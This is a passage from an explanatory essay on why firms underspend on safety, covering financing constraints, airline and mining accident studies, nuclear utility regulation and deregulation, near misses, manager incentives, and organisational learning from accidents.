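The immediate savings from cutting maintenance matter most to a company that is short of money. Missing a loan payment gets it into trouble within weeks, while skipping a month of training or putting off replacing a pipe usually has no consequences for years.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw report that the safety specialists they spoke to repeatedly named budget limits as an obstacle. Safety spending pays off slowly, through less downtime and fewer lawsuits, and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to show investors what the money bought. Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas driller, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7% of its income. Outsiders rarely see such totals, so they may not notice a cut.

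### What a dollar costs when money is short

Suppose the owner of the invented plant is close to running out of cash. Another $1 million of safety spending raises the chance of failure this year by 0.1 percentage points, and failure would cost the owner $500 million in future profits. The spending therefore adds $500,000 to the expected cost of failure, and the $1 million really costs the owner $1.5 million. The plant now minimizes 1.5x + p(x)L, so

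x = $10 million × ln(L/$1.5 billion).

The plant cuts its safety spending from $23.0 million to $19.0 million when it has $10 billion to lose, and from $6.9 million to $2.9 million when it has $2 billion to lose. The annual chance of disaster rises by half in both cases, to 0.15% in the first and 0.75% in the second.

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric studied the fear of going out of business more generally in a 2017 paper that Trout summarizes. In the standard account, a judgment-proof firm loses only its current assets in an accident. Evans and Gilpatric add the future profits its owners lose if damages bankrupt it. If the plant has $2 billion in assets and expects future profits worth $3 billion today, its owners have $5 billion to lose, and it spends $16.1 million a year on safety. With future profits worth more than $8 billion, it would spend more than the $23 million that is best for society.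 Such overspending is unlikely unless lenders are very cautious, because a company with such good prospects could normally borrow enough to survive.

A firm may spend too much on safety if an accident is the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is poor profits, each dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely, and the firm spends even less than it would because of its limited assets alone.

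Evans and Gilpatric prefer minimum asset requirements to insurance as a remedy. Trout objects that a higher minimum would leave more firms close to having to shut down. He also notes that Evans and Gilpatric assume safety spending never raises profits. That assumption is reasonable for pollution control but not for products that sell better when they are safer.

### Airline profits and accidents

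American airlines must disclose their finances even if they are privately owned, and federal investigators record their accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to compare accident rates with operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

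An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the estimated link was stronger and more precise. This makes it less likely that the result arises because good managers make airlines both safer and more profitable.

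Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect. The same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents among them, while large airlines showed no clear link. There were so few accidents that this difference could be due to chance. The difference is clearer in records of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where a margin one point higher went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines but more at large ones. The incident data are less reliable than the accident data, though, because airlines have some choice about what to report.

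Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that federal inspectors may leave them less room to cut safety spending. If inspectors hold an airline to a minimum level of safety, it can't cut spending below what that level requires, even in a bad year.

### Debt and injuries at work

Findings on debt differ in other industries. Filer and Golbe's *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (2003) used OSHA records for 13 large industries from 1972 to 1987. Among firms with low margins, those with higher margins had safer workplaces, as Rose would predict, but so did those with more debt.

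Cohn and Wardlaw found, by contrast, that higher debt went with more injuries. They matched government injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in debt relative to assets was followed by 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which suggests the injuries weren't causing the borrowing.

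They point out that Filer and Golbe used a small sample, didn't compare each workplace with itself over time, and measured safety by rule violations. A company can cut training without breaking a rule. Injuries seem the better measure, although employers record those themselves.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. They then studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. For each event, they compared workplaces of affected companies with similar workplaces at other companies.

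Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8% to 12%, similar to the effect of a random Cal/OSHA inspection. The three events studied affected largely different companies, so any other explanation would have to account for the pattern in all three.

Lenders can also press for cost cuts directly. Loan agreements often give them extra powers if the borrower's finances fall below a set standard. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links lenders' intervention in these cases to worse workplace safety, which it attributes to pressure to cut costs.

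### When business is good

Injuries tend to rise across the economy during booms, when firms have more cash, so a lack of cash can't fully explain them. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied this in American metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. A higher metal price gives a mine more money to replace worn equipment, but it also makes each hour of production lost to safety training more expensive.

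In a study of 16 metals over about three decades, a 1% rise in the world price of a mine's metal was followed by 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more safety violations found by inspectors. A 20% price rise would therefore mean an injury rate about 3% higher. Longer hours and less experienced workers didn't fully explain the increase.

Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by studying companies that own mines producing different metals. If the price of copper rises, such a company has more cash to spend at its gold mine, where an hour of lost production costs no more than before. Injuries fell at mines like this gold mine. Extra money can therefore improve safety, but it may not if the price rise also gives the company a reason to run its plant harder.

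### Just reaching a target

Profitable companies can also be under pressure. According to Charles and colleagues, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that pressure to meet earnings expectations led to higher injury rates. They were higher at companies that met analysts' forecasts or only just beat them. A manager whose company is slightly short of the forecast can make up the difference by delaying repairs or training, which investors are unlikely to notice.

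In another 2017 paper, Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies. Such buyouts usually add debt, which should make safety worse, judging by Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier evidence. The three researchers argue that managers face less short-term pressure once a company leaves the stock market.

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU. Accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were very close to its goal. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that results were above or below the goal. Madsen thinks people unknowingly take risks to reach a goal.

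Rose finds more accidents at airlines with thin profit margins, while Madsen finds fewer at airlines far below their profit goals. The two findings may be compatible, because Rose looked at the margin itself and Madsen judged airlines against their own recent results. An airline with thin margins every year could be close to its goal every year, and both findings would then predict more accidents. Madsen's 915 accidents also range from fatal crashes to a plane hit by a baggage cart, so they are weak evidence about crashes alone.

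### When customers pay for safety

The owner of a regulated electric utility can pass some of the cost of safety on to customers. A state commission sets the utility's prices to cover its operating costs and give it a fair return on its investment (the rate base). If the commission adds a new safety system to the rate base, customers pay for it through their bills.

A utility also has less reason to delay installing a safety system if it can pass the cost on to customers. In Dubin and Rothwell's simulation, waiting a year cuts the price of a $17 million system by $850,000. If customers will cover 90% of the cost, the owner keeps only $85,000 of that saving. They therefore expect utilities to install such systems first in states that let them add all or most of the cost to the rate base immediately.

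A commission may let a utility charge customers for safety spending, but it may also let the utility charge them for the cost of an accident, which weakens the reason to prevent one. For a hypothetical plant with $2 billion to lose, safety spending depends on the ratio of the share of accident costs the utility bears to the share of safety spending it bears.

| Owner's share of safety spending | Owner's share of the $2 billion loss | Yearly safety spending | Chance of disaster per year |
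|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $6.9 million | 0.50% |
| 50% | 100% | $13.9 million | 0.25% |
| 10% | 100% | $30.0 million | 0.05% |
| 10% | 20% | $13.9 million | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10% | $6.9 million | 0.50% |

When customers pay the same share of both, the plant spends as much as it would without price regulation. In the third row, it spends more than the socially best $23 million because other people pay for most of it.

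The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility will buy too much equipment if its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital. Catherine Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, doubts that this effect matters much for running existing reactors, because large cost overruns during construction made utility commissions wary of approving more investment. Commissions can't see how hard managers work to keep a plant reliable, so a careless manager can blame a breakdown on bad luck.

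### The owner of Three Mile Island

After the March 1979 accident, according to Dubin and Rothwell, the commissions in Pennsylvania and New Jersey didn't let the plant's owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), raise prices to cover replacement power until May 1980, 11 months after it arranged its $412 million of credit. They never allowed for the interest on the borrowing. They also removed the plant from the rate base because it was no longer "used and useful", so GPU couldn't charge customers for the interest and dividends it owed on that investment.

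The site's undamaged reactor didn't restart until October 1985. The commissions let GPU earn a return on it only then, and they required customers to contribute to the $1 billion cleanup of the damaged reactor only afterward.

This treatment gave other utilities good reason to avoid an accident. But it also left GPU short of money while it had to clean up a damaged reactor and prepare another to run, when cutting corners could have been especially dangerous. If a commission protects the owner from this kind of financial distress, the owner bears less of the cost of its own carelessness. Dubin and Rothwell expected insurance introduced after 1979 to ease the cash shortage, but thought state commissions would still decide whether a utility recovered financially.

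### Reactors sold to competitive companies

From the late 1990s, many US states stopped setting the price of electricity generation. Utilities moved about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices, either by selling them or by transferring them to unregulated subsidiaries. These companies can't add safety costs to a regulated price, and some people feared they would neglect safety. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in 2000 that a new owner might be committed to nuclear power or might be "only trying to make a quick buck".

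The airline industry, deregulated in 1978, offered no clear precedent. Rose found no increase in accident risk after deregulation in data to 1986, but *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978.

Hausman compared reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, before and after each transfer. The two groups had similar safety records beforehand. Her estimates in 2013 were:

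| Measure of safety | Change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% |
| Total radiation dose to workers | −25% |
| Average radiation dose per worker | −18% |

Hausman's estimates are imprecise, but she could rule out even moderate increases in the number of unsafe events. The estimated reductions were larger after she adjusted for the reactors running more. The published article, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), also concluded that safety improved.

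The improvement is now in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller effect after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in a *Comment* (2019). The evidence that the transfers did not make reactors noticeably less safe is stronger than the evidence that they made reactors safer.

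One reason the feared decline did not happen may be that a reactor makes money only when it runs. According to figures Hausman cites, a nuclear plant costs about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 4.1 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant. If the fossil-fuel plant's cost sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 each day it is off. A regulated utility could pass much of the cost of replacement power on to customers.

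Many of the faults that shut a reactor down also make it more dangerous, so maintenance that prevents them improves both profits and safety. Hausman reports that Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, attribute a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency to the reactor sales, apparently because shutdowns for refueling became shorter. Owning several reactors may also have helped. Entergy, one of the larger buyers, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to fix a generator.

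Filtered vents don't help a reactor run for more days, so the market gives owners no such reason to buy them. A utility whose commission allowed a vent into the rate base could have charged its customers for it, but an owner selling power in a competitive market has to pay for all of it. Hausman's data can't show whether the change of ownership reduced this kind of spending, because her measures cover everyday operation and the risk of a catastrophe isn't directly observable.

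## Why rare catastrophes get too little money

Hausman couldn't observe whether reactor owners spend enough on preventing catastrophes, and the same problem arises in every hazardous industry. A firm spends too little if another dollar of prevention would avoid more than a dollar of harm, counting everyone who might be hurt. To check this, a researcher must know how likely the catastrophe is and how much the extra dollar would reduce that likelihood.

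Owners can't learn much about the risk of a disaster from a clean record. After 30 years without one, a plant's owner can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1%, the best level for the invented plant, would take about 3,000 disaster-free years. A disaster doesn't show that a plant spent too little, either. If a thousand plants each spent the right amount, $23 million a year, they would still have about one disaster a year in total, and investigators would probably find some precaution that the plant that had the disaster hadn't taken.

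The case that firms spend too little therefore rests mostly on reasons to expect underspending. Limited assets and a shortage of cash are two of these reasons, but a large firm with plenty of money can also underspend. Its managers may misjudge the risk or expect to leave before an accident happens, and the firm may gain little from safety work that also helps its rivals.

### Judging risk from a clean record

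Suppose many plants each have a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, and their managers judge the risk only by what has happened at their own plant. After 20 years, about nine in ten plants have had no disaster, so their managers estimate the chance at zero. Most of the others have had one, so their managers estimate it at 5% a year, ten times the true figure. The estimates are right on average, but about nine in ten are too low.

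Twenty years without a disaster should change a manager's estimate of the risk very little. A manager who starts out thinking the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.5% should still put the probability of the higher figure at 48% afterward.

In a 2004 study of laboratory gambles by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people who learned the odds by repeatedly drawing from a gamble chose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Many of them had stopped drawing before the rare outcome ever came up. People who read a description of the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight.

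Written estimates don't fully solve the problem, because people handle very small probabilities badly. According to research that Trout reviews, people tend either to treat such probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and those who worry more are less likely to ignore them. A manager can also know the industry's average risk and still believe that his own plant is safer than average. Most of this research is about consumers buying insurance, but Trout cites work that finds the same biases in managers. Trout adds that older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage these risks better.

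Firms spend less on safety when they underestimate a risk, just as they do when they have less to lose. If the managers of the hypothetical plant think a disaster is one-fifth as likely as it really is, the plant spends $6.9 million a year on safety instead of $23 million.

### Near misses

Near misses may make managers feel safer, even though they show that part of an accident has already happened and so could correct managers' estimates of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers count these events as successes, which lowers the risk they feel even if the risk they would calculate from the data is the same.

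Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect risk-taking with a simulated mission in which participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. In the second experiment, they showed everyone the same data on failures but told only some participants about past near misses. The participants who knew about the near misses were more willing to take the risk.

BP seems to have made a similar mistake at its Texas City refinery. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, the unit that exploded in 2005 had released flammable material from the same vent stack eight times between 1994 and 2004, and BP had not investigated the releases. If each release had a one in ten chance of catching fire, the refinery would have had a 43% chance of getting through all eight without a fire, so avoiding one was weak evidence that the releases were harmless. At those odds, eight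 releases in about ten years would also imply roughly an 8% chance of fire each year, which is very high for a refinery.

A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave people decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. How a company describes an event could therefore matter a good deal. Someone who reads "vapor release, no injuries" in an incident log is more likely to think a disaster was avoided, while someone who reads that the cloud drifted to within 20 meters of a furnace is more likely to think one almost happened.

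### No credit for prevention

Even managers who judge the risk correctly may not be rewarded for reducing it. Suppose one manager keeps a plant's yearly chance of disaster at 0.1%, while another spends less and lets the chance at a similar plant rise to 0.5%. Over five years, there is a 97% chance that neither plant has a disaster. Their bosses then see the same safety record at both plants and lower costs at the riskier one.

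*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, oil and cars. It found that most of the organizations rewarded people who solved problems at the last minute over people who prevented them. The last-minute problem solvers were then promoted and favored others like themselves.

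Cutting maintenance can look like good management. When a supervisor postpones maintenance, output rises at once because the machines keep running, and costs fall. The equipment wears out only later. Breakdowns then take up the time mechanics would have spent on maintenance, which leads to more breakdowns. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

The chemical company DuPont found in 1991 that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Its maintenance managers had been cutting planned work to save money and then paying for emergency repairs. DuPont developed a training game that let staff see the long-term effects of these choices. Direct maintenance costs fell an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, but rose 7% at 23 comparable plants that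 had not.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which would have ended many such programs. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three quarters. One team spent $5,000 and two weeks to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which its members had known how to do for eight years. The change saved $1.5 million a year.

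These success stories come partly from the people who ran the programs, and the plants that joined early may have been better managed to begin with. But if a refinery can overlook a repair that pays for itself in about a day, it could easily overlook one whose benefit is a slightly smaller chance of an explosion. Neglected pumps start to fail within months or years, but a neglected relief valve may show no sign of trouble until the plant needs it.

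### Managers who leave before the accident

If a plant has a 1% chance of disaster each year, a manager who stays for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving before one happens (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), while getting a yearly bonus for cutting costs.

Suppose the invented plant has $2 billion to lose and spends $6.9 million a year on safety, and a new manager cuts that to zero. The yearly chance of disaster rises from 0.5% to 1%. The owners save $6.9 million a year, but their expected yearly losses from disasters rise by $10 million. A bonus of 1% of the savings would pay the manager $69,000 a year. If a disaster would cost the manager $2 million in lost pay and future jobs, the added risk raises the manager's expected losses by only $10,000 a year. The cut would stop being worthwhile for the manager only if a disaster cost him almost $14 million, and few plant managers have that much to lose.

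The real incentive could be even worse because the danger builds up slowly. If corrosion takes five years to make a pipe unsafe, the manager who cancelled the inspections gets the whole saving, and the next manager has to deal with the unsafe pipe. BP ordered its 25 percent cut soon after the 1998 merger, and the Texas City explosion came more than five years later.

Trout cites a large body of sociological research finding that managers often resist safety spending that conflicts with profits. He quotes John Downer, who argues in a book on catastrophic technologies that companies struggle to hold anyone accountable for very rare accidents when managers stay only a few years and investors watch quarterly earnings. Insurance can help by turning a distant loss into a premium that this year's manager must pay. But insurers have a similar problem, because an underwriter can be rewarded for selling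 policies now and leave the claims to a successor.

### Falling injury rates

Managers and boards could still notice the danger if they had a good measure of it, but the measure they see most often is the injury rate. Preventing falls and cuts is largely separate from preventing explosions, so a company can improve at one while getting worse at the other (see the first section).

Suppose a refinery has 20 recorded injuries a year. A campaign for gloves and handrails reduces that to 12, while cuts to pipe inspection raise the yearly chance of an explosion from 0.5% to 1%. If an explosion would be as bad as the one at Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, the higher risk adds about 0.9 expected casualties a year. But in 99 years out of 100, the refinery has no explosion and reports a 40% improvement in safety.

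James Baker's panel, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), found something similar at BP. According to Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel found that the company had made real progress on personal safety but had put less emphasis on process safety, which means preventing leaks, overpressure and similar failures of the plant itself.

After one of BP's five American refineries blew up, a panel examined all of them. It found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about major hazards, at all five, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions At BP's U.S. Refineries*. Reports written after a disaster are often suspect because the investigators know the outcome, but this one is better evidence than most because four of the refineries had not blown up. The panel believed that other companies had similar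 weaknesses, but it didn't inspect them. It also warned that people can become complacent, or "forget to be afraid," when time passes without an accident.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board told BP's senior executives to use new indicators of safety performance. Counts of leaks and overdue inspections are obvious candidates, because both are common enough to show a trend long before an explosion.

### Research that rivals can copy

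Competition between firms can also hold down safety spending, even if every manager judges the risk correctly. Suppose a $20 million research project would find a better way to detect corrosion, cutting expected losses by $5 million at each of ten refining companies. The project is worth $50 million to the industry. But once one company publishes or uses the method, the others can copy it, so the company that paid for the research loses $15 million. If the industry had only two companies, the project would be worth $25 million to each, and either would pay for it alone.

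In reviewing the theory, Trout explains that research is a fixed cost, so a firm with a smaller market share has less output over which to spread it, and that knowledge is easier to copy than equipment. The field evidence is mixed. S. C. Farber and R. E. Martin found in 1986 that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted this finding.

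The shortfall should be smaller when the people at risk are customers who can tell which product is safer. Firms may then compete on safety, and Trout notes that in some models they spend more on it than is efficient.

### Races to market

Suppose two firms are developing the same risky product, and six more months of testing would cost each firm $10 million and cut its chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%. If a disaster would cost the firm $2 billion, testing saves it $40 million on average. But if a firm that tests while its rival doesn't has an extra 5% chance of losing a $3 billion market, testing also costs it $150 million on average. Neither firm tests, although each would be $30 million better off if both did. They could agree to test, but each would have to trust the other, and antitrust law can make such agreements difficult.

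Boeing's 737 MAX seems to be an example of competition working against safety. A U.S. House committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus's A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Airlines and passengers have more reason to care about an aircraft's safety than customers do about a refinery's, so one might have expected competition to favor safety in this market.

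Competition can also leave the decision to run a dangerous process to whichever firm is least worried about it. If ten firms each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging the process to be safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead with it. Trout calls this the "unilateralist's curse" and points out that it arises even if every firm has good intentions.

### Expecting a rescue

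A government can't credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. Firms that expect this help and don't pay for it in advance have less reason to be careful. Economists call this charity hazard. If the invented plant would otherwise pay the full $10 billion but expects the government to cover 30% of it, its safety spending falls from $23.0 million to $19.5 million a year.

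The clearest evidence comes from finance and insurance. Trout points to the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008, and to the federal program that has backed American terrorism insurers since 2002. That program collects money from insurers only after an attack. He cites evidence that it made them less careful than insurers under similar programs in other rich countries. The government used to cover reactor owners directly under the Price-Anderson Act. It phased that out, partly because of concern about charity hazard, and made the owners insure each other instead.

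It is less clear that expected rescues affect safety spending at refineries and oil wells. The government seems to have given BP only limited help after the Macondo blowout. BP relied on public emergency services, but Trout's brief look at the case suggests that the government got its money back. Japan paid for a rescue after Fukushima, but it also took control of Tokyo Electric Power, whose shares lost most of their value. An owner who expects the government to save the plant and the victims, but not the shareholders, still has a strong reason to avoid the accident.

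Governments may also punish an industry after a disaster, as Germany did when it ordered reactors to close after Fukushima. Firms that expect such punishment have more to lose from an accident, and Trout notes that they can't also fully expect a bailout.

### Reasons for doubt

Much of the evidence on how people misjudge risk comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers there know the true odds and can randomly choose who hears about a near miss, so they can show that people are making an error. But participants usually have little at stake and decide alone in a few minutes, whereas a refinery has engineers, written procedures and visits from insurers. Tinsley and colleagues found the near-miss effect among people with different levels of experience with the hazards, so it is not limited to novices. Still, no experiment has measured how much such errors reduce a firm's safety budget.

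Field evidence involves real money and real danger, but nobody knows the true odds, and most detailed accounts come from companies that have had a disaster. Because both kinds of evidence point in the same direction, these errors probably reduce spending on preventing rare disasters at some firms. The evidence doesn't show that most firms spend too little.

The public can also push spending too high. People overestimate dangers that are easy to picture, and radiation frightens many of them, so politicians and regulators may demand precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. American nuclear licensees generally pay well over the NRC's own figure to avoid a given radiation dose, and overreaction probably caused some of the jump in terrorism insurance prices after September 11.

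Dread does not necessarily lead firms to spend on the right precautions, however. Nuclear plants spend the extra money on reducing routine radiation doses, which they measure all the time, while the NRC decided not to require the filtered vents that would matter only in a meltdown. A plant can spend too much on reducing routine doses and too little on guarding against an accident that could force a city to evacuate.

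Overestimating the chance of disaster also does less damage than underestimating it by the same factor, at least on the curve assumed for the invented plant. If its managers bear the full $10 billion and overestimate the chance tenfold, they overspend, and the mistake costs society $14 million a year. If they underestimate it tenfold, they spend nothing on safety, and the mistake costs $67 million a year.

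## Learning from a firm's own accidents and its rivals'

Managers who misjudge a risk can correct their estimate after an accident at their own plant or a rival's. An accident can also show engineers a hazard they didn't know about. If firms learn in these ways, they should become safer as they gain experience.

Researchers often describe this with a learning curve, in which the accident rate falls as a power of accumulated experience. For an airline that has made n flights,

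accident rate = A × n^(−b),

where A sets the starting level and b is the speed of learning. If b is 0.2, doubling the number of flights multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so each doubling cuts accidents per flight by about 13%. An airline that makes the same number of flights every year gets its first 13% between year one and year two. After year ten, the next 13% takes another ten years.

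Economists first used the learning curve to study production costs, such as those of shipbuilders and car makers (Haunschild and Sullivan 2002, *Learning from Complexity*). Airline accident rates have fallen in a similar way. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86. With the learning exponent b at 0.2, experience would have to grow about 12,000-fold to produce that fall. The true b could be higher, but jets, better instruments and new regulations also arrived in those years, and a simple learning curve attributes the whole fall to experience.

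### Accidents with varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its rate in the next, after adjusting for its size, age and profits.

In Haunschild and Sullivan's study of airlines, the variety of causes behind an airline's past accidents and incidents mattered much more than the number of those events. One more past event was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average rate of 4.1. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in the variety of causes was associated with 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 40% of the average.

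An airline executive gave an example of why this might be. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane and had an accident. Within a year, mechanics at the same airline fixed an engine problem but forgot to replace the covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Considered alone, each accident looks like individual carelessness. When the airline compared them, it found a shared cause in its culture, which put on-time departures first and so rushed both the pilot and the mechanics.

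Airlines with more varied accidents had fewer pilot errors later, which fits the idea that variety discourages managers from simply blaming the pilot. Repeated accidents with the same single cause reduced later accidents of that kind, but not accidents with several causes.

The effects of the number and variety of accidents are hard to separate in this data, because airlines with more accidents usually have more kinds of accident. The correlation between the two measures was 0.82.

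### Do the statistics exaggerate learning?

Other researchers have reported that organizations learn from failure in several industries. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that space launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and lost the knowledge gained from success more quickly, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Ji-Yub Kim and Anne Miner have linked experience to better survival among banks, though bank failures are very different from refinery explosions.

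Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argue that a common method in this research finds learning even where there is none. The method uses the numbers of past successes and past failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so nothing was learned. In one simulation, each past failure still seemed to cut the chance of another by 3 percentage points, a statistically significant result.

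This can be seen by dividing the record into pieces that each end at a failure. Within a piece, successes add up until the failure comes, so more past successes seem to make failure more likely. The chance of failure hasn't really risen, so the calculation offsets this by making past failures seem to reduce it. The usual significance test also becomes unreliable. In the simulations, it gave a significant result about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

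Bennett and Snyder say the launch study and Haunschild and Sullivan's have a similar design, but they did not rerun either analysis. The launch study seems more vulnerable to their criticism, because Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window instead of a running total, and their main result concerns the variety of accidents, not the number. When Bennett and Snyder looked at how one liver transplant affected the next few at the same hospital, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

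### Accidents at other firms

A firm knows more about its own accidents, but the rest of the industry has far more accidents to learn from. The 174 smallest airlines in Haunschild and Sullivan's data had about two recorded events each in 15 years, too few to learn much from.

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) compared how American coal mines learned from their own accidents and from those at other mines between 1983 and 2006. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. According to BYU, a fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, but cut the chance at any other American mine by only 2.5% to 3%.

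The extra caution after a mine's own fatal accident can do little for safety across the industry. The average mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years, and the caution lasts about five years, so it affects a typical mine only 2% of the time. The effect on other mines is smaller, but it applies to all of them at once. The data include about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year.

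That figure may be too high. If each of the 39 accidents cut the risk at all other mines by 2.5%, together they would cut it by more than 60%, which is hard to believe. Mining was becoming safer for other reasons at the time, and the estimate may include some of that improvement. The 85% is also uncertain because it rests on few cases. If all mines were equally dangerous, chance would produce only seven or eight repeat accidents within two years of the 938.

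Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, using quarterly records of underground mines from 2000 to 2014. After a death at a mine, less serious accidents there fell by 14%, but they found no significant change in severe ones. In the second year after a disaster that killed five or more people, less serious accidents at other mines in the same state fell by 18% and the rate of deaths fell by 80%.

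The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different kinds of accident. Gowrisankaran and colleagues show that public attention to a disaster is concentrated near the mine where it happened, so a large accident nearby may change a manager's views more than a single death at his own mine.

A firm's accident rate also affects whose accidents it learns from. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned more from their own accidents when their accident rate was near the level they aimed for, and more from other railroads' accidents when it was far from that level. Bennett and Snyder's criticism also applies to this study.

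The largest airlines, which fly many types of aircraft, were the only ones that didn't benefit from variety in their own accidents. Their accident rates did fall as the whole industry flew more miles, possibly because they have staff who analyze other airlines' accidents or because regulators press them harder. But total miles flown rises every year, so it also reflects better aircraft and stricter rules.

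### Investigators and shared reports

A rival's accident can teach as much as a firm's own only if someone finds out what caused it and tells the rest of the industry. The firm that had the accident often has reasons to keep quiet, because its findings could help the people suing it. Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours*, separate four ways in which railroads can learn from accidents:

- A railroad analyzes its own accident.
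- It copies what another railroad did after an accident.
- It adopts an outside agency's recommendations after a particular accident.
- A regulator changes the rules after studying the pattern of accidents across the industry.

Firms can also learn about safety from outside information, sometimes through a public body. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, so a small airline can read about hundreds of accidents at other operators.

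Firms don't always act on lessons that other firms publish. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 but Air France had not made them, according to Haunschild and Sullivan.

Shared reporting systems let firms also learn from events that did no harm. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that encouraging people to report more incidents leads a firm to fix more causes, which in time lowers the risk of disaster. This is a theory, and the first visible effect of encouraging reports is a rise in reported incidents. After the Federal Aviation Administration introduced computerized surveillance in 1984, airlines' recorded incidents rose substantially. A manager or regulator who treats such a rise as a sign of worsening safety would punish the firms that report the most.

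Fear of blame also discourages reporting. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, a researcher who asks executives what share of their organizations' failures deserve blame. The executives usually answer 2% to 5%, but say that 70% to 90% are treated as blameworthy. Madsen recommends that accident investigators spend less effort on punishing people and more on working out exactly what happened.

### How quickly the lessons fade

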